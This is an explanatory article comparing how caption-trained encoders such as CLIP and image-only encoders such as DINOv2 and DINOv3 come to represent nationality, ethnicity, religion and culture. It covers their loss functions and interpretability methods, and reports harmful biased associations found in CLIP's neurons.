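# What captions teach image encoders about nationality, ethnicity, religion and culture

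## Image encoders, their training and what it means to hold a concept

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other software to use. Each encoder's embeddings have a fixed length, which is 1,536 numbers for the largest encoder in Meta's DINOv2 family and 4,096 for the largest in its successor, DINOv3. A single number rarely means anything by itself, but when the whole list is treated as the coordinates of a point, pictures with similar content tend to be near one another. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Most current encoders also produce a list for each small square patch of the picture, which preserves information about where things are.

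Developers train image encoders in two main ways. Image-text training uses pictures with captions, mostly text that appeared beside the picture on a web page. Image-only training uses pictures without captions or labels. One encoder might be trained on a photograph of a street party with the caption "Carnival in Salvador, Brazil", and another on the same photograph with no caption. The two could well learn to represent Brazil differently, and nationality, ethnicity, religion and culture more generally. It matters whether they do, and whether the captions are the cause, because developers build the same few encoders into many systems.

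### Where encoders are used

The best-known use of image encoders is in multimodal language models, the chatbots that accept pictures. The encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a small connecting layer converts those into a form the language model can use. If the encoder gives two pictures nearly identical numbers, the language model has almost no way to tell them apart. The choice of encoder therefore matters to developers. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) combined 70 encoders with three language models to build 210 such models, looking for a way to predict with little computation which encoder will work best.

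*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most multimodal models use an encoder already trained for another purpose. A common choice is SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder from Google trained on 40 billion image-text samples. More recently, the makers of Kimi K3 have trained the encoder from scratch together with the language model, and other developers have dropped the separate encoder altogether. In the from-scratch models that Brown and colleagues built, the vision part still learned from words, because the only training signal came from predicting text.

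Image encoders are also used outside chatbots. *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control* (2026) compares SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and DINOv2 as the vision part of robot control systems. According to Meta's *Introducing DINOv3*, the World Resources Institute uses DINO to measure the height of tree canopies, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses it for Mars exploration robots. An encoder's concepts of religion hardly matter for a map of tree heights, but they matter a lot when the pictures show people. Researchers who audit datasets now use encoders to sort people by apparent race, which has its own problems.

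### Captions and pictures, or pictures alone

OpenAI's CLIP is the standard example of image-text training, and its name now also covers a family of models built by the same method. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2021 in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together so that each picture's embedding would be close to the embedding of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Because pictures and texts share one space, CLIP allows zero-shot classification, in which a user classifies a picture without further training by checking, for example, whether it lies closer to "a photo from Brazil" or "a photo from Peru".

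The training set held 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To collect them, OpenAI drew up 500,000 search queries and looked for pairs whose text contained one of the queries, keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. The list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. OpenAI then added word pairs that occur together unusually often, the titles of much-searched Wikipedia articles, and entries from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Language was therefore used both to choose the pictures and to train on them.

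The DINO series, from Meta, is the standard example of image-only training, which uses no captions or labels. Two copies of the network, a "student" and a "teacher", receive different crops of the same picture, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. It also learns to match the teacher's output on patches hidden from the student. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023) argues that training without captions is an advantage, because a caption only approximates what a picture contains and an encoder trained on captions may miss the rest.

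DINOv2 was trained on 142 million pictures. The team started with 1.2 billion unique images from crawled web pages, in which they blurred identifiable faces. They then selected pictures that looked like those in existing collections, including ImageNet (a large set of pictures sorted by object category), Google Landmarks and several sets with finely divided categories. For *DINOv3* (2025), Siméoni, Vo and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped these by appearance and sampled evenly across the groups, which gave 1.689 billion pictures. They then added pictures retrieved for their similarity to chosen collections, as well as ImageNet itself and a set of street-level photographs.

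An "image-only" encoder gets its training signal from images alone, but human categories still influence which images are used. People sorted ImageNet into WordNet categories long before anyone used it to select pictures for DINOv2, and Google Landmarks is a collection of places that people thought worth naming. The pictures also contain writing, such as shop signs, posters and text on Instagram posts, which reaches the encoder as pixels. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) found that the two largest DINOv3 models they tested, unlike DINOv2, place many written country names near the names of their capitals.

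The families also now overlap. SigLIP 2 combines captions with training tasks from image-only encoders, and an add-on called dino.txt connects DINOv2 to text. *TIPSv2* (2026) puts both in a separate category, "combined approaches". The contrast between the families is clearest in the original CLIP and DINOv2, which is one reason researchers still compare those two models even though both are old.

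Even that comparison is seriously flawed, because CLIP and DINOv2 differ not only in captions but in almost everything about their pictures: how many there are, where they came from, whether they were selected by words or by visual likeness, and whether the faces are visible. Suppose that CLIP groups Brazilian scenes together and DINOv2 does not. The cause could be captions, or it could be that CLIP's training set has more pictures of Brazil. For any concept that rests on human appearance, the blurred faces in DINOv2's web crawl could also explain the difference. Brown and colleagues make the general point that published multimodal models differ in data, architecture and computing power all at once, so comparing them cannot isolate any one cause. Separating the effect of captions from that of pictures requires training two encoders on the same pictures, with captions for only one of them.

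### Three senses of having a concept

Saying that an encoder "has" the concept *Brazilian* can mean that some part of it responds specifically to Brazil, that its embeddings contain enough information to pick out Brazilian pictures, or that it associates Brazilian pictures with something else, such as pleasantness or crime. Researchers test each of these claims with a different tool, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

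**A dedicated feature.** A feature is a direction or unit inside a network that responds to one recognisable kind of content. The raw units seldom behave so tidily: one unit may respond to several unrelated things, and one thing may be spread over many units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites the encoder's activations (the numbers at some layer inside the network) as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds the original numbers from that list. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, used, an activation vector $x$ becomes

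$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are what the autoencoder learns. Training makes $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ while penalising non-zero entries in $f(x)$. Their list had 24,576 entries, and each one is a candidate feature.

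The autoencoder is trained without labels, so a researcher names each entry by looking at the pictures that activate it most strongly. The name is a hypothesis, which the researcher can test by changing the entry's value, rebuilding the activations, and checking whether the output of the system that uses them changes as the name would predict. Failing to find a feature is weaker evidence than finding one. An autoencoder is unlikely to devote an entry to Brazil if few of its own training pictures show Brazil, even if the underlying encoder does represent it.

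**Information that a classifier can read out.** A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings, meaning that the encoder itself no longer changes. For an embedding $z$ it computes a weighted sum

$$w \cdot z + b$$

and answers "Brazil" if the result is above zero. The researcher fits the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ on pictures with known countries, then counts the correct answers on pictures held back from the fitting. Accuracy well above chance means that the information is in the embeddings, and in a form simple enough for a weighted sum to extract. Developers use linear probes routinely to compare encoders; Siméoni and colleagues tracked DINOv3's progress during training in this way.

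In probing, the concept comes from the researcher's labels. A probe for Brazil may succeed by combining small clues from vegetation, road paint and roof tiles, which doesn't show that the encoder groups Brazilian pictures together. It may even succeed by using accidental features of the test set, such as one photographer's camera.

A sparse autoencoder computes each feature's value as a weighted sum of the activations and sets negative results to zero. So if it has a clean Brazil feature, a linear probe on the same activations should also detect Brazil in the kinds of picture the feature responds to. But a linear probe can succeed even if the autoencoder has no clean Brazil feature.

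**An association.** An embedding association test measures whether one group's embeddings lie closer than another's to a given set of attributes. It descends from the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which times how quickly people pair, for instance, flowers or insects with pleasant or unpleasant things. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted it to pictures. Take two sets of target pictures, $X$ (Brazilian streets) and $Y$ (Portuguese streets), and two sets of attribute pictures, $A$ (pleasant) and $B$ (unpleasant). For each target picture $w$, compute how much closer it lies to $A$ than to $B$ on average:

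$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread over all the target pictures together:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X}s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}s(w,A,B)}$$

In an invented example, the Brazilian streets average 0.04, the Portuguese streets average 0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.03, so $d = 1$. When the groups are equal in size, $d$ always lies between −2 and 2. To judge whether chance could produce the result, Steed and Caliskan pool the target pictures, divide them into two equal groups in every possible way, and count how often the difference is larger than the one observed.

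The value of $d$ depends only on the difference between the two averages and on the spread. Averages of −0.01 and −0.04 would also give $d = 1$, even though both sets of streets would then lie closer to the unpleasant pictures than to the pleasant ones. If every number in the example were ten times smaller, $d$ would still be 1, so a large $d$ can come from a very small difference in the embeddings.

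The attributes also make encoders harder to compare. With CLIP, a researcher can use the word "pleasant", because CLIP embeds text and images in the same space. An encoder trained only on pictures has no text embeddings, so the researcher must choose pictures to represent pleasantness. Values of $d$ obtained in these two ways do not measure quite the same thing.

Stevens and colleagues found a feature in CLIP that responds to the skyline of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The nearest candidate in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to lamps, so only CLIP passes the test for a dedicated feature. This doesn't settle how DINOv2 would do with a linear probe, which needs only enough scattered clues, not a Brazil feature. CLIP's feature may also not respond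 to an ordinary side street in Recife, and a probe on CLIP could still do badly when tested on such streets.

The association test can disagree with both. An encoder with an excellent Brazil feature may show a $d$ near zero between Brazilian and Portuguese streets because it places both equally close to the pleasant pictures. The test may also give a large $d$ for an encoder that doesn't represent Brazil at all, because the Brazilian pictures happen to contain more sunshine and so do the pleasant ones. Steed and Caliskan explicitly warn of this risk. A positive result strictly concerns the sample pictures, and it extends to the social category only if the sample represents that category and not another that looks similar.

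### Nationality, ethnicity, religion, culture and race

The word "Brazilian" can mean several things at once. Nationality is a legal tie between a person and a state. Ethnicity is membership in a group with a shared ancestry, language or history, and depends in part on how people identify themselves. Religion covers belief, practice and affiliation. Culture is the most loosely defined of the four and includes food, festivals, buildings, music, dress and manners. A woman in São Paulo may hold a Brazilian passport, have four Japanese grandparents, attend Mass and dance at Carnival.

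A photograph directly shows very little about nationality, ethnicity, religion or culture. It may show a flag, a church or a costume, from which a viewer guesses the rest. The Brazil feature in CLIP responds to scenery and national symbols, so it is evidence that CLIP has learned something about the country and its culture, but not that it can tell Brazilian people from Portuguese people. Testing that requires a different set of pictures.

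Race adds a further complication, because most audits of how encoders treat people rely on datasets with race labels. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a public collection of 400 million captioned web pictures, which other developers have used to train CLIP-type models. Their seven categories were Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They note that earlier datasets put both race (Black, White) and ethnicity or cultural context (Hispanic, Southeast Asian) under the heading "race". They call this inherently inconsistent but keep the scheme so that their results can be compared with earlier work. Brazilians, for example, could fall under most of the seven labels. The label that might seem to fit them best is "Hispanic" in one part of the paper and "Latino" in another, but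 Brazilians, who mostly speak Portuguese, are Latin American and usually not counted as Hispanic.

The labels also record how a person looks to an observer, and observers disagree. Two human annotators who labelled the same 648 pictures agreed on race and ethnicity with a Cohen's kappa of 0.654, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic classifier agreed with the humans almost as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.638. Much of the disagreement was over whether a person was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, or whether a person was East Asian or Southeast Asian. The classifier labelled more than half of the people in the collection "unclear".

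The way Girrbach and colleagues chose training examples for that classifier narrows the categories further. They searched for pictures whose captions mentioned a related country or term, had three multimodal language models label the people in them, and kept only those on whom all three agreed. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it favours people who look the way one would expect from captions and models. The classifier was also a fine-tuned version of SigLIP, an encoder itself trained on captions.

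## How captions make nationality a training target

CLIP's features group pictures that DINOv2's features keep apart. Stevens and colleagues hypothesize that this is because captions provide a signal for grouping pictures that look different but have related meanings, which training on pictures alone doesn't provide. The two models' loss functions show how this could work for nationality. A loss function computes the number that training tries to make small, so an encoder tends to learn whatever lowers it.

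### CLIP's loss

CLIP trains on batches of $N$ pictures with their $N$ captions. Its two encoders turn each picture and each caption into an embedding of length 1, and training then computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ between every picture $i$ and every caption $j$. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, which gives a grid of more than a billion similarities. Only the 32,768 on the diagonal compare a picture with its own caption.

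A softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities. It divides each similarity by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, raises $e$ to the result, and divides by the total. CLIP does this once across the captions for each picture and once across the pictures for each caption:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}$$

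So $p_{ii}$ is the probability that picture $i$ gives to its own caption, in competition with every other caption in the batch, and $q_{ii}$ is the probability that caption $i$ gives to its own picture. The loss averages the negative logarithms of both:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log p_{ii} + \log q_{ii}\right)$$

A probability of 1 adds nothing to the sum, and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69. The temperature determines how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities. At $\tau = 0.1$, a caption whose similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times the probability, and at $\tau = 0.01$ it gets about 22,000 times the probability. CLIP learns the temperature during training, starting from 0.07. Radford and colleagues kept it from falling below 0.01 because lower values made training unstable.

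Predicting the exact words of each caption proved slow, so the encoder was trained on the easier task of picking out the right caption as a whole. A word therefore matters only if it helps distinguish one image-caption pair from the others in the batch. If a batch contains only one football picture, recognising football is enough to find its caption, but if it contains several, the encoder needs another detail that separates their captions, which may be the country.

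Large batches make this kind of competition common. Girrbach and colleagues audited LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web pictures, and counted 1,779,961 captions containing the word "China", more than for any other country. A random batch of CLIP's size from that collection would include about 145 of these captions, though some presumably use the word to mean porcelain.

### A batch of three

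Take three pictures with short captions: the Brandenburg Gate ("landmark, Germany"), German football fans ("football, Germany") and Argentine fans ("football, Argentina"). Suppose the text encoder represents each caption as one content component plus one nation component, equally weighted and scaled to length 1. Suppose also that different components are at right angles and the temperature is 0.1.

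Now compare two image encoders. One represents only the content of a picture, so the German fans' picture is pure "football". The other represents content and nation equally, as the captions do. For the German fans' picture, the results are:

| | Content only | Content and nation |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to "landmark, Germany" | 0 | 0.5 |
| Similarity to "football, Germany" | 0.71 | 1 |
| Similarity to "football, Argentina" | 0.71 | 0.5 |
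| Probability of its own caption | 0.50 | 0.987 |
| Loss | 0.69 | 0.013 |

The content-only encoder can rule out the landmark caption but can't distinguish between the two football captions. Encoding the nation as well removes nearly all of the loss.

A nation component helps the Brandenburg Gate picture less, because it is the only landmark in the batch. Even without one, the picture matches its own caption with a probability of 0.998. But the loss also measures how well each caption matches its picture. If the football pictures have nation components and the gate does not, the caption "landmark, Germany" has a similarity of 0.71 to the gate and 0.5 to the German fans, so it matches the gate with a probability of only 0.89. Adding Germany to the gate's embedding raises that to 0.993.

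The gate and the German fans now share one of their two components, so the cosine between them is 0.5, up from 0 in the content-only encoder. The cosine between the German and Argentine fans has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The gate and the German fans become similar even though CLIP's loss never compares two pictures directly, because each picture moves towards its own caption and both captions contain the word "Germany".

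The example assumes that the captions already share a component for Germany. But CLIP also trains its text encoder, and with only three pairs it could reach a lower loss by placing the three captions at right angles to one another and each picture exactly on its caption. The average loss would then be about 0.0001, against 0.009 for the encoder with content and nation, and the gate and the fans would share no component. This would amount to memorising the pairs, which is much harder with 400 million pairs and embeddings of limited length. Reusing one component wherever "Germany" occurs is a more compact alternative. That is a plausible reason to expect a nation component, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one.

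A theorem comes close to supplying the missing step. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023), in *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, showed that matching pictures with captions can be equivalent to matching pictures with each other. The pairs are then two pictures drawn from the same caption:

$$P(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_{\text{caption}}\big[P(x \mid \text{caption})\,P(x' \mid \text{caption})\big]$$

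Their example is three pictures of a "funny dog" that differ in pose and style. They proved the result for a loss related to CLIP's that penalises wrong pairs differently. The theorem also treats each caption as a single item and doesn't model the words inside it. So it links the gate directly to the German fans only if both sometimes appear under the same caption, such as plain "Germany". If their captions share only one word, the link depends on how the text encoder handles that word.

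The same paper compares CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method that matches altered copies of the same picture. The researchers trained both on the same 15 million pictures and estimated how often each method links pictures from different ImageNet classes. This error rate was 0.60 for CLIP and 0.85 for SimCLR. This is good evidence that captions connect pictures by content, but the classes were types of object, not countries.

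### DINO's loss

DINO's training matches different crops of the same picture. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) describes the original version, which takes two large crops from each picture, each typically covering more than half of it, and several small ones. The student network receives all the crops and the teacher only the large ones. Each network outputs a list of scores for every crop it receives, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The positions in the list work like unnamed categories, since nobody decides beforehand what they stand for.

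Write $P_t(x)$ for the teacher's probabilities on crop $x$ and $P_s(x')$ for the student's on crop $x'$. If $V$ is the set of all crops from one picture, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the large ones, the loss for that picture is

$$L_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{x \in \{x_1, x_2\}}\ \sum_{\substack{x' \in V \\ x' \neq x}}\ \sum_{k} P_t(x)_k \log P_s(x')_k$$

where $k$ runs over the categories. The loss is small when the student's answer on one crop agrees with the teacher's confident answer on another. Only the student learns from the loss directly. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's past weights.

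Both networks could satisfy this loss by producing the same output for every picture. To prevent that, Caron and colleagues subtract a running average from the teacher's scores, which stops one category from dominating. They also use a low temperature for the teacher, which stops the probabilities from becoming uniform.

Every crop in the formula comes from the same picture. The loss compares one part of the Brandenburg Gate with another, and one part of the crowd of German fans with another, but no term rewards similarity between the two pictures. An encoder that gives them a cosine of 0.5 can therefore have the same loss as one that gives them a cosine of 0, provided that both encoders match each picture's own crops equally well.

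The pictures affect one another slightly because they pass through the same network and contribute to the same running average, but neither route carries the information that both are German. Hidden-patch matching also stays within one picture. DINOv2 adds the KoLeo regulariser (Oquab et al.), which does compare different pictures, but it pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch.

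Experiments suggest that matching crops of the same picture is essential to how DINO learns. In *Two Global Crops Suffice*, Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026) retrained DINO on ImageNet with parts of its method removed or altered. They then tested how well the encoder could match points on two different objects of the same kind, such as the same body part on two animals. Trained with two large crops per picture, it matched 31.2% of the points correctly (32.0% with eight small crops added). When the team instead trained it to match crops from two different pictures of the same ImageNet category, this fell to 7.3%, and its accuracy at classifying pictures by their nearest neighbours fell from 72.4% to 31.0%. So pairing German pictures might not be enough to give DINO a concept of Germany. However, the experiment was small by current standards and used object categories, whose members look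 far more alike than the gate and the fans do.

### What could link the pictures without captions

DINO may still place different pictures close together if they contain similar parts. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, explain this with cars. Two cars may look different, but a tight crop of a tyre could come from either. Training makes the tyre crop agree with other crops of both cars, which draws the two cars together. Their theory covers losses that contrast one picture with others. DINO's loss doesn't do that, but the reasoning about crops seems to carry over.

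A German flag could link the pictures as the tyre does, if one flies near the gate and another hangs in the stadium. The word "Deutschland" on a banner and a scarf could also link them. Typical street furniture or house fronts might connect other German scenes. The limited number of output categories also encourages grouping, because the network has to put many pictures in the same category.

All these links follow appearance. Photos of German and Argentine fans probably look far more alike (grass, seats, floodlights, raised arms) than photos of German fans and the Brandenburg Gate, so an encoder that groups by appearance should separate football from monuments long before it separates Germany from Argentina. DINOv2's training set, selected partly for its likeness to Google Landmarks, may well contain many views of the gate. Those would help the encoder recognise the gate, but not connect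 it with football.

### Where the account is still a hypothesis

The three-picture batch shows that CLIP's loss can reward an encoder for representing nationality. Real CLIP models have features that respond to particular countries, as we would expect from this, but differences in the training pictures could also have produced them. The example is also much simpler than web data, because every caption in it names a country.

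Many real captions don't mention a location. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, sampled English captions that mention any of 20 common subjects, such as houses, cars and beaches, and used a language model to work out the country from any place names. In three large public datasets, between 55% and 58% of these captions gave no location. In Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the LAION web collection, the share was 20% for captions mentioning flags, 67% for cars and 85% for living rooms.

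Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) proved in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that, under ideal conditions, contrastive training on images and text recovers whatever factors the two have in common. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the result to faulty captions in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*. In their model, if captions always omit a factor, or sometimes replace it with a random value, the learned embeddings do not depend on that factor.

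Taken literally, this would mean that occasional random errors about the country are enough to remove nationality from CLIP. That is hard to believe of a real model, and the proof doesn't require it, because it assumes factors that vary continuously, which countries do not, and an idealised loss in place of CLIP's. It also assumes that every caption omits the same factors, but only some real captions name the country. Daunhawer and colleagues also guarantee only that training recovers the common factors as a group. Nationality and content could remain mixed together, so a linear probe might detect Germany even if the model has no feature dedicated to it.

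Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, analysed a simpler model in which omissions have a milder effect. With linear encoders and a simplified loss, the similarity between a picture with features $\mu$ and a caption with features $\nu$ is approximately

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}\,\mu_i\,\nu_j$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the covariance, over the training data, between feature $i$ in pictures and feature $j$ in captions. Suppose that captions name the country in a random 45% of cases. The covariance between German-looking content and the word "Germany" is then 45% of what it would be with complete captions, which weakens the link but does not remove it. On this model, flags should acquire a strong connection to their countries and living rooms a weak one. This seems closer to what one would expect of CLIP, though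 real encoders are not linear.

CLIP's loss also works against the grouping it creates. In the three-picture batch, half of the German fans' remaining loss comes from their similarity to the caption "landmark, Germany", which counts as a wrong answer. *Multimodal Contrastive Training for Visual Representation Learning* (2021) describes the same problem in image-only training, where every other picture counts as a mismatch even if it shows something very similar. The damage may be small. In 2023, Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find and remove the most similar mismatches in SimCLR's training, which raised ImageNet accuracy only from 61.2% to 61.4%. Adding each picture's nearest neighbour in CLIP as a correct match raised it to 67.4%. These results don't show how strongly mismatches weaken a concept of Germany, because ImageNet's categories are not national.

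Captions train image encoders much more on some countries than on others, just as caption writers name some groups of people more readily than others. Among the captions in Basu and colleagues' study that gave a location, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0%, all of Africa for 3.8% and all of South America for 1.8%. These shares depend heavily on the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% in the Spanish ones.

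Captions also attach different subjects to different countries. Basu and colleagues found that the pictures from Norway mostly showed mountains, scenic views and bridges, while those from Mexico showed a wider range of subjects, including police and migrants. If CLIP learns a nation component from pairs like these, it will associate "Norway" with scenery and "Mexico" partly with policing, even though it was trained only to match pictures with captions.

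## Country, religion and ethnicity neurons in CLIP

In March 2021, two months after announcing CLIP, OpenAI published a study of the units, or neurons, inside its image encoder. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found single neurons that respond to countries, world regions and religions. They called many of the neurons multimodal because the same neuron responds to photographs of a subject, drawings of it and pictures of its written name.

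The team found multimodal neurons in every CLIP model they examined. They focused on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, which has about 2,560 neurons in its last convolutional layer. They sampled 50 of these neurons and judged 76% interpretable. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense by itself, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6%.

### How the team identified a neuron

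The simplest method was to run a large set of pictures through CLIP and look at the ones that activated a neuron most. The team also turned English words into pictures of text and listed the words that activated each neuron most.

A third method, feature visualisation, creates a new picture. A program repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation, and the result shows what the neuron responds to. This works badly for a neuron that responds to a country's flag, its buildings and its politicians, because the program either blends them all together or draws only one. Goh and colleagues therefore steered the program towards a theme, such as faces, architecture or text. They trained a linear probe on CLIP's earlier layers to distinguish pictures of that theme from ordinary pictures, and then maximised

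$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $g(x)$ is the list of activations in an earlier layer, $f$ computes the neuron's activation from that list, $w$ holds the probe's weights, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards activating the neuron. The second rewards showing the theme, but counts only the earlier activations that also affect the neuron.

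All three methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most, which are rare by definition. For a few neurons, the team also examined weak and negative responses by dividing the neuron's range of activation into equal steps and sampling pictures at each step. A person then sorted the pictures into categories without knowing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, labelled more than 1,500 pictures this way.

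The resulting plots estimate, for example, what share of the pictures at a given activation show a flag, not what share of flags activate the neuron. A neuron could barely respond to most pictures of Kenya and still look like a perfect Kenya detector on such a plot, because the pictures it missed would be a tiny share of the huge number with activations near zero.

### Region neurons

Region neurons respond to country and city names, architecture, public figures, distinctive clothing, wildlife, local scripts and the faces of the region's most common ethnicity. Many also respond to the right part of a world map, even one without labels.

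The regions differ greatly in size. One neuron responds to bears, moose, coniferous forest and the top third of a world map, so the team called it a Northern Hemisphere neuron. Others cover Europe, the United States, the US West Coast or New York. A neuron for a large region often stays inactive when a neuron for a smaller region within it responds. The general United States neuron, for example, mostly doesn't respond to the names of American cities.

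To count region neurons, the team looked at the five words that activated each neuron most. For 64 neurons, or 2.5%, all five were explicitly geographic. This count misses neurons whose top words only imply a place, such as "hockey" for Canada or "volkswagen" for Germany. Allowing for these, the team estimated that about 4% of the neurons (roughly 100) were regional, or up to 8% (roughly 200) on a looser definition.

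Models differ in which regions have their own neuron. Every model had an Australia neuron, but some had no neuron for the United Kingdom, which seemed to be part of a Europe neuron instead. Goh and colleagues concluded that the number of training pictures can't fully explain which neurons form. They suggested that a region is less likely to get its own neuron when it belongs to a larger natural group.

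Africa had three neurons in RN50x4, and the team put its share of the region neurons at about 4%, although around 15% of the world's people live there. Africa's share of the located captions that Basu and colleagues sampled was similar, at 3.8%. Those captions came from other datasets, so the match may be a coincidence, but we would expect it if CLIP's detail about a region roughly follows how often captions name it.

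These neurons respond partly to spelling. The team built an embedding for each word by taking CLIP's activations for a picture of the word and subtracting the average over 10,000 words. The nearest neighbours of "France" included "French", "Paris" and "Notre", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". In an older set of embeddings learned from text alone, the nearest neighbours were other countries, such as Austria and Belgium. Arabic, Chinese and Japanese script also activates the neuron for the matching region, but the team found no case in which CLIP understood a word in a non-Latin script. The training captions were in English, so Arabic writing in a picture could help predict a caption about the Middle East even if CLIP could not read it.

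### Ethnicity

Goh and colleagues sorted the neurons into families, including ones for age, gender and facial features, but none for ethnicity. They found that ethnicity is represented mostly by region neurons. The clearest evidence comes from an Africa neuron for which they labelled more than 400 pictures.

Flags, country names, maps and other national symbols activated the neuron most strongly. Medium activations were far more common and mostly reflected ethnicity, with the neuron responding to people of African descent. The team suggests this is because a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present in every picture of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. If so, the neuron would presumably also respond somewhat to a Black Londoner photographed against a plain wall. The neuron combines nationality with ethnicity, so a probe or classifier that relied on it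 would tend to confuse them.

The neuron's activation was negative for people of other descent and for the British flag. Its most negative activations were often for weapons and military vehicles. The team speculates that CLIP learned to associate the neuron's main country with peace. Negative activations would have little direct effect on CLIP's output, because the network replaces negative values with zero before passing them on.

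The neuron also shows how uncertain the labels are. The team calls it the East Africa neuron, but the country name that activates it most is Ghana, which is in West Africa. They acknowledge that they lacked the cultural knowledge to interpret the differences between the three Africa neurons. Girrbach and colleagues found that even careful labellers often disagree on ethnicity labels.

### Religion

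The religion neurons respond to a particular religion's symbols, images, buildings and texts. The team describes them in much less detail than the region neurons and doesn't say how many there are. Their fullest example is a Jesus Christ neuron, which they group with the neurons for individual people. It responds to crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus and his written name, and its visualisation shows a baby in the arms of the Virgin Mary.

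Like the Brazil feature, this is evidence that CLIP groups the imagery together, but it doesn't establish that CLIP can tell whether someone in an ordinary photograph is Christian.

Islam appears in the study mainly in association with violence. One neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack", "Horror" and "Afraid", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". To check that this wasn't a quirk of one neuron, the team compared the word embeddings described above, which use the whole layer. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", higher than with any other word that didn't contain "terror". This is stronger evidence than the single neuron, although it comes from pictures of words rather than of Muslims.

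### Terrorism, immigration and gorillas

In its announcement of the study, OpenAI listed three associations it considered harmful. A "Middle East" neuron was associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron responded to Latin America, and one neuron responded to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. OpenAI compared the last with earlier incidents in which photo-tagging systems had made the same association.

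Goh and colleagues describe the first of these the other way round, as a terrorism neuron that responds to the Middle East. They classify it and the immigration neuron as "secondarily regional", meaning that each responds mainly to something else and only weakly to a region. Other examples are an entrepreneurship neuron that responds to California and a cold neuron that responds to the Arctic. They warn that a weak response to part of a map may be accidental, and recommend checking it on several maps and with the names of places in the region.

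Which topic the neuron mainly represents matters to anyone using the model. If it is mainly about the Middle East, a photo of an ordinary street in Amman could activate it strongly, adding whatever the neuron contributes towards "terrorism". If it is mainly about terrorism, the same photo might activate it only slightly. The published descriptions don't settle which is closer to the truth.

Captions could plausibly produce the terrorism and immigration associations, much as captions in Basu and colleagues' sample partly link Mexico to police and migrants. They are a less obvious explanation for the gorilla neuron. Dark skin and dark fur look somewhat alike, so an encoder trained without captions might also learn to respond to both. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

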